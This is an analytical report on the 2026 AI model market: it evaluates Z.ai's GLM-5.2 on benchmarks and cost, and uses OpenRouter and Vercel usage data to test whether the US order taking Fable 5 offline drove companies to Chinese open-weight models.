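Z.ai's own API is legally riskier for American companies. If a programmer pastes unpublished source code into a prompt, their employer might be exporting software to a firm on the US Entity List without a licence. Using an American host avoids this problem because Z.ai never receives the prompt.

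Z.ai promises "no regional limits" in its model card, the page that accompanies the download. The licence imposes no such limits, but laws on hosting and use still do.

### How good the model was

Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index. The company's *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, compared with 44 for both MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 for Kimi K2.6 and 40 for GLM-5.1. The 11-point gain over GLM-5.1 is large given that the two models are the same size.

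Outsiders also ran three of the tests on Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*. The table combines those results with the Intelligence Index.

| Outside test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis) | Nine tests combined | 51 | 56 | 55 |
| FrontierSWE (Proximal) | Long programming projects | 74.4 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| SWE-Marathon (Abundant AI) | Very long programming projects | 13.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
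| PostTrainBench (its organisers) | Improving other language models | 34.3 | 37.2 | 28.4 |

DeepLearning.AI reports a PostTrainBench score of only 34.1 for Opus 4.8, which would put GLM-5.2 narrowly ahead. Either way, GLM-5.2 was close to Opus 4.8 on two of the three tests from the model card and far behind on the longest projects. David Sacks, the White House adviser, called GLM-5.2 "just a tick below Opus 4.8". His description fits the Intelligence Index scores but is generous for SWE-Marathon, where Opus 4.8 scored twice as high.

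Z.ai's own figures give a similar picture. All of them are percentages.

| Test in Z.ai's figures | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 81.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 62.1 | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| NL2Repo | Writing a whole program from a description | 48.9 | 69.7 | 50.7 |
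| DeepSWE | Difficult programming tasks | 46.2 | 58.0 | 70.0 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 99.2 | 95.7 | 98.3 |

Z.ai seems to have reported these figures reasonably honestly, since it included several tests that its model clearly lost. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Artificial Analysis measured 78% for GLM-5.2, three points below Z.ai's result. Z.ai allowed up to four hours for each task, and a stricter time limit could lower the score.

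The model was weaker on difficult academic questions. Z.ai's figures put it about nine points behind Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, although Z.ai tested GLM-5.2 only on the questions without images. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* also found that GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models at reasoning outside mathematics.

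Comparisons with Fable 5 varied more. Several rankings use Elo ratings, which are based on people or AI judges choosing the better of two answers. On Design Arena, which ranks visual design work, GLM-5.2 finished about 10 points ahead of Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, that implies winning about 51% of direct comparisons, practically a tie. On Code Arena's web development ranking, Fable 5 led by 61 points, which implies winning about 59% of comparisons.

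The gap was much wider on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of long office projects. Fable 5 scored 1,587, Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. At those ratings, Fable 5 would beat GLM-5.2 about 86% of the time. A company that needed Fable 5's performance on this kind of work could not have replaced it with GLM-5.2.

The shutdown also improved GLM-5.2's position in the rankings. Eastmoney reported that it was the best "available" model on Code Arena, which was true only because Fable 5 was offline. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, described it as the first Chinese model in the global top three on a major benchmark. DeepLearning.AI ranked it third among available models on the Intelligence Index, behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It would almost certainly have ranked fourth had Fable 5 been online.

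### About seven months behind

Lambert estimated that GLM-5.2 was 204 days, or about 6.8 months, behind the best closed models. That is the time between Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, and Z.ai's publication of GLM-5.2's weights.

Lambert chose Opus 4.5 because it had made Claude Code useful for a much wider range of work around the start of 2026. Lambert had predicted an "explosion in usage" once an open model reached the same level. After using GLM-5.2 and seeing other researchers' reactions, Lambert concluded that it was the first open model to reach that level. Its lag behind Opus 4.5 was within the six to nine months that many people in the field already estimated, but it surprised Lambert, who had expected the gap to grow as American companies bought far more computing power.

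The estimate depends heavily on the judgement that the two models were equally useful. In February, the GLM-5 Team had already described the earlier GLM-5 as comparable to Opus 4.5 on average across eight benchmarks. Counting from that claim would make the gap less than three months. Lambert's method measures performance less precisely but is probably closer to what customers care about, because a model can do well on benchmarks and still be frustrating to work with.

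It also measures how long an open model took to match an older closed one, and matching Fable 5 could take longer. Lambert pointed out that Fable 5 relied more on scale and the most advanced chips than the Opus models did. Tang was more optimistic and predicted that an open-weight model with Fable 5's abilities would arrive before the first quarter of 2027.

Lambert's estimate is a reason to expect that use of open models would have grown even without the June order. If many companies had been waiting for an open model that could do what Claude Code did in January, GLM-5.2 would have attracted them.

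### The cost of a task

Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25, while GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of the market during the Fable 5 ban, quotes a VentureBeat report that GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 on several long programming tests at one-sixth of the cost. That ratio matches the token prices, since a million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost $5.80 from Z.ai and $35 from OpenAI.

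But the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens a model uses. In the same study, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens per task, compared with 41,000 for Opus 4.8 and 16,000 for GPT-5.5. The costs below assume these are output tokens.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per task | Output cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 42,000 | $0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | $30 | 16,000 | $0.48 |
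| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | 41,000 | $1.03 |

GPT-5.5's output tokens cost almost seven times as much as GLM-5.2's, but GPT-5.5 uses fewer of them, so its output for a whole task costs only about 2.6 times as much. Switching from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 therefore saves about 62% on output per task, compared with 85% per token. Switching from Opus 4.8 saves about 82% both per task and per token, because Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 use nearly the same number of tokens. The financial case for switching was therefore stronger for Anthropic's customers than for OpenAI's.

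Most of GLM-5.2's tokens go into its reasoning, which users pay for but may never read. One developer compared this reasoning to "the internal monologue of an anxiety disorder patient" because it was repetitive and full of self-doubt. The model has two reasoning settings, High and Max. The Decoder reported that High achieves nearly the same results with far fewer tokens, so users can avoid some of the expense. The published scores generally use Max.

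The total cost also includes input tokens, which add up quickly when a model rereads a long conversation at every step. Artificial Analysis estimated that GLM-5.2 cost about $0.46 per task in total on its Intelligence Index. On the longer AA-Briefcase projects, it averaged $2.40 per task, compared with $31 for Fable 5. A company that did not need Fable 5's extra quality could save a lot by using GLM-5.2.

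GLM-5.2 was expensive for an open model, however. Artificial Analysis measured costs of $0.31 per task for Kimi K2.6, $0.18 for MiniMax-M3 and $0.05 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Customers who cared only about price already had cheaper open models before June. GLM-5.2's advantage was that it came close to Opus 4.8 in quality at a fraction of the price.

Individual programmers often pay by subscription. Z.ai's coding plans cost from $12.60 to $112 a month, and The Stack reported that engineers were starting to question paying $200 a month for programming help from Opus. But Z.ai's average API price roughly doubled between the start of the year and the end of August. Because GLM-5.2's weights are public, customers can compare Z.ai's price for the model with those of other hosts, which limits how much Z.ai can charge.

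### Newer models from Z.ai

Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3, on August 14, about two months after releasing GLM-5.2, with the weights to follow, according to SemiAnalysis. The new model has the same design and size as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai trained it for another month on long tasks. In the company's own programming test, GLM-5.3 completed over 50% more tasks from start to finish than GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.3-Flash, also released in August, has only 320 billion weights, with 18 billion active per token. Z.ai says it outperforms GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price. Companies that switched to GLM-5.2 in June to save money could therefore save much more by switching again in August.

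Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2* now marks the model as deprecated and recommends GLM-5.3 instead. On the newer and much harder Terminal-Bench 4.1, GLM-5.2 scores 1%.

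## What the usage data show about cause

The one usage figure in AFP's July 9 story was the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the model router OpenRouter, which fell from 55% of tokens in January to 33% in June. Most of that fall came before the government ordered Fable 5 offline. *Quantitative Analysis*, the study of the Fable 5 ban, puts the three companies' share at 33.0% in the week of June 2–8, before Fable 5 went on sale, and at 29.4% in the week of June 23–29. If AFP and the study counted tokens the same way, about six-sevenths of the fall between January and late June happened before the order.

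Most of the other data also suggest that the restrictions had a small effect. Open models were gaining quickly in the spring, a new model accounted for the clearest gain in June, and Google, which faced no restriction, lost more ground than Anthropic.

### What the routers measure and miss

OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens each model processes, so anyone can follow daily changes. It handled 47.1 trillion tokens in the week ended June 15, according to Hwang, a reporter for South Korea's DigitalToday. Vercel's gateway handles less, tens of trillions of tokens a month. But Vercel also estimates spending by multiplying each request's tokens by the model's list price, ignoring any discounts. Each of Vercel's monthly reports covers the previous month, so the "July" index describes June.

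Both routers' figures leave out much AI use, including Claude bought directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, and ChatGPT used through a subscription. They also leave out open models that companies run on their own machines and traffic through private gateways inside corporate networks. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* treats these gateways as a separate category from the public routers.

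Specialist hosts of open models handle a lot of traffic. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reported in early November that Fireworks said it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customers' customised models alone. That is about 280 trillion a week, more than OpenRouter's total for all models in a week later that month. Lambert calls the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

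The figures leave out Claude and ChatGPT subscriptions, which makes open models look more popular than they are, and companies' own servers, which makes them look less popular. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that among businesses that pay for AI through the finance company Ramp, only 6.1% paid for a platform serving open models in July, up from 4.5% in January.

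Data from a router are also likely to miss the customers with the most to fear from another shutdown. A hospital or a foreign ministry that wanted protection would probably test a model for months and then run it on its own machines, so its tokens would never pass through OpenRouter.

Vercel's headline share for open-weight models also understates their total use, because it counts only the models that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai serve themselves on the gateway. It leaves out Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, as well as Kimi models that customers reach through another host. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) calls this method conservative.

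The rule also affects what a rise in the share can show about motives. A company that moved to GLM-5.2 on an American host, to avoid depending on either Anthropic or a server in China, would not add to the share. The share rises when customers send tokens to the Chinese developers' own services. Some of these customers may have chosen an open model because they could move it to another host later, but using the developer's own service suggests they were more likely looking for a low price.

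### The trend before June 12

Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the week ended November 22 was the 30th in a row in which Chinese models used more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter. The lead therefore began in the week of April 27, more than six weeks before the order to Anthropic.

American companies were also switching to Chinese models well before June. These models had handled more than 30% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter since February. The eWeek article *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg and GuruFocus, reported that the share was roughly 60% by July, up from less than 10% a year earlier. It described cost as the simplest explanation.

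*The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a June 2 post by the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), put open-weight models at 69.1% of OpenRouter tokens from models that could be classed as open or closed. Tunguz edited the page in August, so the figure could be newer than June 2. But the post does not mention GLM-5.2, and four Chinese developers of open models had a similar share, 66.8%, in the weekly figures for June 2–8. Tunguz found that demand jumped when developers released new models and then settled at a higher level.

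Vercel's data show the rise month by month. The April figures come from Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* and later editions, and the August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). DeepSeek's May share comes from *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume*, Host Hunters' copy of Vercel's report.

| Month in 2026 | Four open-weight developers, share of tokens | Same four, share of spending | DeepSeek alone, share of tokens |
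|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | Under 1% |
| May | – | Under 4% | 17% |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | 22.6% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | About 25% |
| August | 56% | 14% | – |

The jump from 11% to 29% is weaker evidence of a reaction to the June order than it first appears. DeepSeek gained about 22 percentage points between April and June, while the four companies together gained only 18, so the other three must have lost share overall, even though one of them, Z.ai, had a new model. DeepSeek also made most of its gain in May, when every Anthropic and OpenAI model on the market was available as usual.

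Usage on one day in late June suggests that the order did not raise the open-weight share much. On June 24, twelve days after the order, open-weight models handled 28.4% of Vercel's tokens, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). The average for June was 29%. One day may not be typical, but a large, lasting move to open models after June 12 should have put the June 24 share well above the monthly average.

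### Week by week through June

*Quantitative Analysis* used OpenRouter's daily data to calculate each developer's share of prompt tokens, the text customers send to models. The table groups its figures. The order came on Friday of the second week, and GLM-5.2 became available on OpenRouter on Tuesday of the third.

| | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens counted | 24 trillion | 29 trillion | 32 trillion | 32 trillion |
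| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

Z.ai seems to have won most of its new business from companies that already used Chinese models. Between the second and fourth weeks, the other four Chinese developers together lost 8.5 points of share, while the three American companies together lost 2.9. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost, but the table doesn't support this well.

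The study seems to have changed the denominator for its percentages partway through. The eight developers' shares add up to almost exactly 100% in the first two weeks, which leaves no room for Alibaba, xAI and many others on OpenRouter, but to 97% and 95% in the last two. If every week is recalculated as a share of the eight developers' total, Z.ai gained 7.0 points between the second and fourth weeks, while the other Chinese developers lost 5.6 and the American developers lost 1.4. About four-fifths of Z.ai's gain was therefore still matched by losses at other Chinese companies. Shares cannot show what individual customers did, but there is no sign in them of a mass move from Claude to GLM.

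Google's losses are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the restrictions caused the shift, because the government had not restricted Google's models. From the first week to the last, Google lost 3.2 points and Anthropic lost 1.5, while OpenAI gained 1.1. Google's loss was nearly as large as the three companies' combined fall of 3.6 points.

The fall was hardly faster in June than before. From mid-January to early June, the three companies lost about 22 points in 20 weeks, or roughly one a week. Over the next three weeks, they lost 1.2 points a week by the study's percentages, or 0.7 after the recalculation. If the order had driven many users away from American models, the rate should have changed more clearly.

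#### Anthropic's volume

Anthropic's share fell partly because the whole market grew. In the first week, it had 19.1% of 24 trillion tokens, or about 4.6 trillion. According to the study, its total was 5.95 trillion in the week Fable 5 launched and 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. Its customers used about 23% more tokens in late June than in the first week, before Fable 5 launched, but about 5% fewer than in the launch week. Some decline was inevitable once nobody could use Fable 5.

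The 23% is probably too high. The study counted 24 trillion and 29 trillion tokens in the first two weeks, while Hwang reported that OpenRouter's own totals were 44.6 trillion and 47.1 trillion. The study left out output tokens and probably some developers, which could explain its lower totals. But its count also grew faster from the first week to the second, by 21% compared with OpenRouter's 6%. If Anthropic's shares are applied to OpenRouter's totals for those two weeks, followed by the study's 5% decline, a rough estimate still puts Anthropic's volume about 8% above its early June level.

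#### The three days without Fable 5 or GLM-5.2

OpenRouter did not offer GLM-5.2 until June 16, so for three days its customers had neither that model nor Fable 5. If the order had led them to look for any decent open model, use of the older GLM-5.1 should have risen somewhat during those days.

| Date | GLM-5.1, billions of prompt tokens | GLM-5.2, billions of prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| June 2–12, daily average | 63 | 0 |
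| Saturday, June 13 | 41.9 | 0 |
| Sunday, June 14 | 35.7 | 0 |
| Monday, June 15 | 50.1 | 0 |
| Tuesday, June 16 | 231.5 | 30.2 |
| Wednesday, June 17 | 345.5 | 254.8 |
| Thursday, June 18 | 224.0 | 296.7 |
| Friday, June 19 | 66.8 | 265.0 |
| Saturday, June 20 | 30.8 | 202.8 |
| June 22–30, daily average | 30 | 300 |

GLM-5.1's use fell over the weekend, as expected, but on Monday it was still 20% below its earlier average. It more than quadrupled on Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 reached OpenRouter. Z.ai's new model clearly increased GLM's use more than the order had in the previous three days.

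Strangely, the release first boosted the older model. *Quantitative Analysis* suggests that programming tools may have sent requests to GLM-5.1 automatically, or that developers tried both versions, but it has no evidence to show which happened. Automatic switching is common on routers. In April, 3.5% of requests on Vercel's gateway succeeded only after the first route failed and the gateway tried another, so a model's traffic can surge without anyone deciding to use it.

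This test is narrow because GLM-5.1 was not the best open model available. DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3 would have been better choices for someone who wanted a safe alternative to Fable 5 that weekend, but the study gives no daily figures for either. MiniMax's share rose from 12.0% to 15.6% in the week of the order, but most of that week came before the order, and the share fell to 11.6% the next week.

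The daily figures also explain the 0% for Z.ai in the weekly table. The study apparently left GLM-5.1 out of its weekly shares. That model was handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or 1.8% of the study's total. In the last week, GLM-5.2 alone handled about 300 billion tokens a day, or 6.6% of the total, very close to the table's 6.7%. Z.ai's real share rose from just under 2% to about 7%, which is a large increase but smaller than the table shows.

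On Vercel, GLM-5.2's daily volume grew about 50-fold between June 16 and the end of the month. Much of that growth reflects very low volume on the first day, since on OpenRouter the model reached roughly its late June level within two days. Its customer count on Vercel grew much faster than its token volume, which suggests that many teams were trying it on small jobs.

The order may still have helped GLM-5.2. Z.ai advertised the model as an answer to the restrictions, and some people who tried it on June 17 would probably not have heard of it otherwise. The router data don't distinguish these users from others. But a model this strong and cheap would have attracted many users even without the order.

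### Tokens and dollars

Open models' share of tokens is much larger than their share of spending, because their tokens are cheap. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Anthropic took 65.1% of estimated spending in July on 29.8% of tokens. Dividing the share of spending by the share of tokens gives a company's average price relative to the whole gateway:

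- **Anthropic:** 65.1 ÷ 29.8 = 2.18 times the gateway's average price.
- **Everyone else:** 34.9 ÷ 70.2 = 0.50 times the average.
- **Ratio:** 2.18 ÷ 0.50 = about 4.4.

An average Anthropic token therefore cost about 4.4 times as much as an average token from anyone else. By the same method, an average token from outside the four open-weight developers cost about six times as much as one of theirs in July. Vaughan-Nichols calculated a ratio of 7.8 for August.

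Price differences this large make token share a poor measure of customers leaving. Suppose a company that uses only Claude builds a simple chatbot on a cheaper model, and the chatbot uses twice as many tokens as the company's existing work. Claude's share of the company's tokens falls from 100% to 33%, though the company has not cancelled anything. At July's price ratio of 4.4, Anthropic would still receive 69% of the company's spending on the two models.

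The pattern was similar on Vercel's gateway, where total tokens grew by 59% in July. Anthropic's share fell by two percentage points, but its customers sent it nearly 50% more tokens than in June. Large customers also rarely have to choose one supplier. In April, teams with more than 10 million requests a month regularly used an average of 35 models.

An effect of the order is more likely to show up in spending, since Fable 5 was expensive. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, then returned to 65.1% in July, when Fable 5 came back. The loss of Fable 5 could explain part of that dip, although Anthropic's share had also been 61% in April. OpenAI's share rose from 13.3% to 16.1% in June, while the four open-weight developers stayed below 4%. If customers replaced expensive Claude work because of the order, they seem to have bought more from OpenAI.

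Open models made their first real gain in spending in July, when their share more than doubled to 8.6%. Moonshot AI and Z.ai accounted for over 90% of the growth, mostly through GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16. Google accounted for most of the spending that the big closed-model companies lost. Good new models explain this shift more easily than fear of restrictions does, because Fable 5 was back on sale and the US government had not restricted Google.

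Google's share of tokens on Vercel fell even more, from 38% in April to 10.7% in July, and DeepSeek picked up most of what Google lost in July. The change was concentrated in consumer products such as personal assistants, where companies make huge numbers of simple requests. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about a sixteenth of the gateway's average price, and answering everyday questions hardly requires Fable 5.

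#### Why price mattered more in 2026

The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis on a personal website, compared 358 models on OpenRouter and found that the median closed model cost 5.6 times as much as the median open one. It found no measurable change in that gap since 2023, but this is weak evidence that the gap stayed the same, since the data fit anything from a fall of about 23% a year to a rise of 86%. Still, a price gap that already existed in 2023 cannot alone explain why so many customers moved in 2026.

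The quality customers got at the low price had risen. Tunguz later compared the best open-weight model with the best model of any kind on a set of standard tests. The open model averaged 47.5% of the leader's score in the first thirteen weeks of the data and 70.9% in the last thirteen. The gap was smallest in the week of May 25, when DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 80%. Open models had therefore become good enough for much more work shortly before the order.

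Companies were also paying more attention to their bills. Hwang reported that several American AI companies had replaced flat subscriptions with charges per token, and that Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta had begun to cap AI use or steer employees to cheaper models. OpenRouter's income reflects the same pressure. The company takes about 5% of what customers spend, so its income per token roughly follows the average price. According to Asplund, income per token had fallen by about 60% since March, as Chinese open models grew to more than half of all use.

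### Who used Fable 5 after its return

In Fable 5's first four days, Vercel's customers sent it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, its daily volume on Vercel went back almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before.

The share of July users who were new does not show how many of the first customers left. If 100 teams had used Fable 5 in June and all of them returned in July, when 900 others tried it for the first time, nine in ten July users would be new even though nobody had left. Teams had only a few days to try the model in June but a month in July, so most July users would probably be new in any case. Showing how many customers left would require the share of June's teams that returned, which Vercel did not publish.

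The volume figure suggests that the first teams used Fable 5 less. If all of them had returned at their June level, the new teams would have pushed the total above June's. There are several possible reasons. Teams often test a model heavily in its first days and then use it less. Fable 5's new classifier passed more programming requests to Opus 4.8, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9. Some teams may also have decided not to rely on a model that the government had taken away once. Vercel's figures do not show whether they moved to open models, to OpenAI or back to Opus 4.8.

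Demand from the new teams is easier to interpret. They started using Fable 5 just after a widely reported shutdown, and it grew to 13.2% of all spending on the gateway, second only to Opus 4.8. Many customers evidently thought the risk of another shutdown was acceptable. That risk is fairly small on a router, because a team can easily switch to another model. A company planning to build a product around Fable 5 for several years might have been more careful.

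### From August to early December

Open models gained more on Vercel after the restrictions ended than while Fable 5 was offline. The four developers' share of tokens rose from 36% in July to 56% in August, with a record of 62% on August 22. By October it was above 70% for the first time, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that the average price per token fell by 23.2% in August.

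OpenRouter grew rapidly over the same months. The September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The October figures come from *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times. The November figures come from Yicai Global and from *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026).

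| Week | All tokens | Leading Chinese models | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 7–13 | 127 trillion | 61.2 trillion (48%) | 21.8 trillion (17%) |
| October 5–11 | 172 trillion | 86.7 trillion (50%) | 19.0 trillion (11%) |
| November 16–22 | 210 trillion | 111.2 trillion (53%) | 19.2 trillion (9%) |

The November totals for each country cover only the nine most-used models, and the earlier totals appear to do the same. The remaining models handled 38% of November's tokens, so the true American share must be higher than 9%. This way of counting can also exaggerate weekly changes. In the October week, the Chinese total rose by 51%, or about 29 trillion tokens, while OpenRouter's total grew by only 6 trillion. Many of those extra tokens must have come from models outside the top nine, possibly other Chinese ones.

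Not all open models are Chinese, either. One of the three American models in November's top nine was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model that OpenRouter offers for free.

A single cheap model now dominates the total. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 handled 33.6 trillion tokens in the week ended October 25, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and about 65 trillion in the November week. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed the model at 77.8 trillion for the week, down 28%. That drop was about 30 trillion tokens, or two-thirds of all the tokens OpenRouter handled in a week in early June. Because one model's use can change this much in a week, attributing any particular rise or fall to a political event is risky.

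American models still do much better when measured by spending. Writing software to carry out a planned task was the largest category on OpenRouter in November, with 16.2% of all spending. 陈 reported that Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the spending in that category, more than twice as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro in second place.

Some of the growth since August could be a delayed reaction to June. A large company might need months to approve a new supplier, and some may have started that process the week Fable 5 became unavailable. But router customers can switch models in minutes, and they do so often. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November that models on Vercel's gateway had a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic ran on models less than two months old. At that rate, customers choosing a model in October were mostly comparing products that did not exist in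 June.

### Data that could separate the causes

Records for individual accounts would help most. OpenRouter and Vercel know which accounts used Fable 5 between June 9 and 12. An analyst could check whether those accounts moved more of their work to open models after the order than similar accounts that used only Opus 4.8. Both groups faced the same prices and could try the same new models, so a bigger move among Fable 5's users would suggest that losing access had caused it. However, people who try a model in its first four days also tend to try the next one quickly. The analyst would have to adjust for this, using the two groups' behaviour around an earlier launch, such as DeepSeek's in the spring, to estimate how large the difference normally is.

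That comparison would miss customers who never used Fable 5 but feared losing Opus 4.8 next. Location could help identify them. Lutnick's order named foreign nationals, so a company in Toronto had more reason to worry about the next order than one in Chicago. GLM-5.2 became available in both cities at the same time and price. If Canadian and European accounts moved to open models faster than American ones after June 12, but not before, fear of restrictions would be the most likely explanation. OpenRouter can evidently sort its customers by country, since Bloomberg reported a figure for American companies.

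Daily figures for older open models would provide a simpler check. DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Kimi K2.7 were available before the order and did not change that weekend. An analyst could compare their use on June 13–15 with their use on the previous Saturday to Monday. A clear rise in all three before GLM-5.2 reached OpenRouter would be good evidence that the order had an immediate effect.

The effect of price would be easiest to see among OpenAI's customers, who had to wait until July 9 for the cheaper GPT-5.6 models. If they were switching to open models because of price, the switching should have slowed after that date. If they were switching because they worried about government control, the end of the limited launch might have reassured some of them, but a lower price would have made little difference to the rest.

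Data on where customers ran their open models would also help. Someone looking for the lowest price might use DeepSeek's own service, while someone worried about losing access would have more reason to use a host they could replace, or their own machines. Vercel already classifies some of its data by model as well as by provider, so it could publish this breakdown for June and July. Databricks, which runs a gateway for large companies, tracks how many suppliers each customer uses, but its count starts on July 20, too late for a comparison with the weeks before the order.

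## How companies and foreign governments responded to the loss of access

Several companies have publicly explained why they changed models, which router data cannot show. Those that moved work to Chinese open models mostly said they did it to save money or get better results. Foreign governments reacted more directly to the June 12 order, which had named their citizens, but mainly with statements and existing plans.

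### Companies that switched and companies that stayed

Lindy, a San Francisco start-up that sells AI assistants for email and calendars, made the most complete switch. Its founder, Flo Crivello, said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that Lindy had been spending more on Anthropic than on pay for its more than two dozen employees. Crivello moved all of Lindy's traffic to DeepSeek V4, which was about ten times cheaper. The order cannot have caused the switch, because *The Substitution Wave in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) quoted the announcement on June 7, two days before Fable 5 went on sale.

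Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, was also sending some prompts to cheaper models by then, according to Tunguz. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, later wrote in a post that Coinbase was using GLM-5.2 and Kimi 2.7 and had cut its AI spending nearly in half. Trivium China's *US tech firms is cost-optimizing AI spend with Chinese models* (2026) dates the post to June 26, two weeks after the order. Coinbase's developers could still pick any model, according to The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models*, so the company seems to have added suppliers without dropping the American ones.

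Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* argued that the risk of sudden government action had led more companies to adopt Chinese models. But the article said Coinbase, its main example, was responding to "soaring fees". Coinbase's savings also came partly from steps other than using Chinese models.

The table lists five more companies. The details about Airbnb come from NPR and *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026), which also covers DoorDash. Fortune reported on Thomson Reuters and Harvey.

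| Company | What it did | When it was public | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service | 2025 | Quality, speed and cost |
| Lindy | Moved everything from Claude to DeepSeek V4 | By June 7, 2026 | Cost |
| Coinbase | Made GLM-5.2 and Kimi its usual models | June 26 | Cost |
| Comment.io | Stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI | July 15 | Quality |
| DoorDash | Gave simpler programming work to Kimi | By July 26 | Quality and cost |
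| Thomson Reuters | Replaced Claude with a Qwen-based model for document review | Late August | Cost and specialisation |
| Harvey | Built a legal model on Kimi K3 | By late August | Performance on legal work |

Shopify also used Chinese models to cut costs, according to *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026). Uber's use of them is less certain. Nikkei Asia reported that Uber had acknowledged using Chinese AI internally, but the company did not answer NPR's question about it. Its chief executive has said Uber spent a year's AI budget in one quarter.

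Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, had tested Kimi before the order. According to figures Tunguz quoted, extra training raised Kimi 2.6's score on 100 legal tasks from 11% to 15%, while Claude Opus scored 14%. A one-task lead means little, but the whole set cost $84 with Kimi and $954 with Opus, or $5.60 and about $68 per correctly completed task. Those savings gave Harvey a reason to be interested in open models regardless of the order.

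Comment.io, which is building a document editor for programmers and AI agents, chose closed American models instead. Its chief executive, Jon Gordner, told NPR that a cheaper model was not worth it if the company then spent two or three weeks fixing the model's mistakes. Comment.io was weeks old in mid-July, so it made this choice around the time of the restrictions or soon after. Gordner also said that Anthropic and OpenAI were selling subscriptions at a steep discount, and he expected to look at open models when the discounts ended.

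These explanations may be incomplete. NPR found that many companies avoid publicising their use of Chinese models because the subject is politically sensitive. A company would have even less reason to announce that it was protecting itself from its own government, whereas investors like to hear about lower costs.

Most of the people who did cite the restrictions were advising or observing customers. Chen and Soni reported for Reuters on July 2 that some experts thought the restrictions had increased demand for GLM-5.2. One of them, Brian Tse of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said developers abroad increasingly saw the risk of relying only on American APIs. Yuchen Jin of the cloud company Databricks called demand for GLM-5.2 "astonishing", according to The Stack, but didn't attribute it to the order. Haitham Mengad of Stems Labs, a customer who had lost access to Fable 5, compared the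 model to a drug in an AFP story carried by Hürriyet Daily News, but the story did not report that he had switched to another model.

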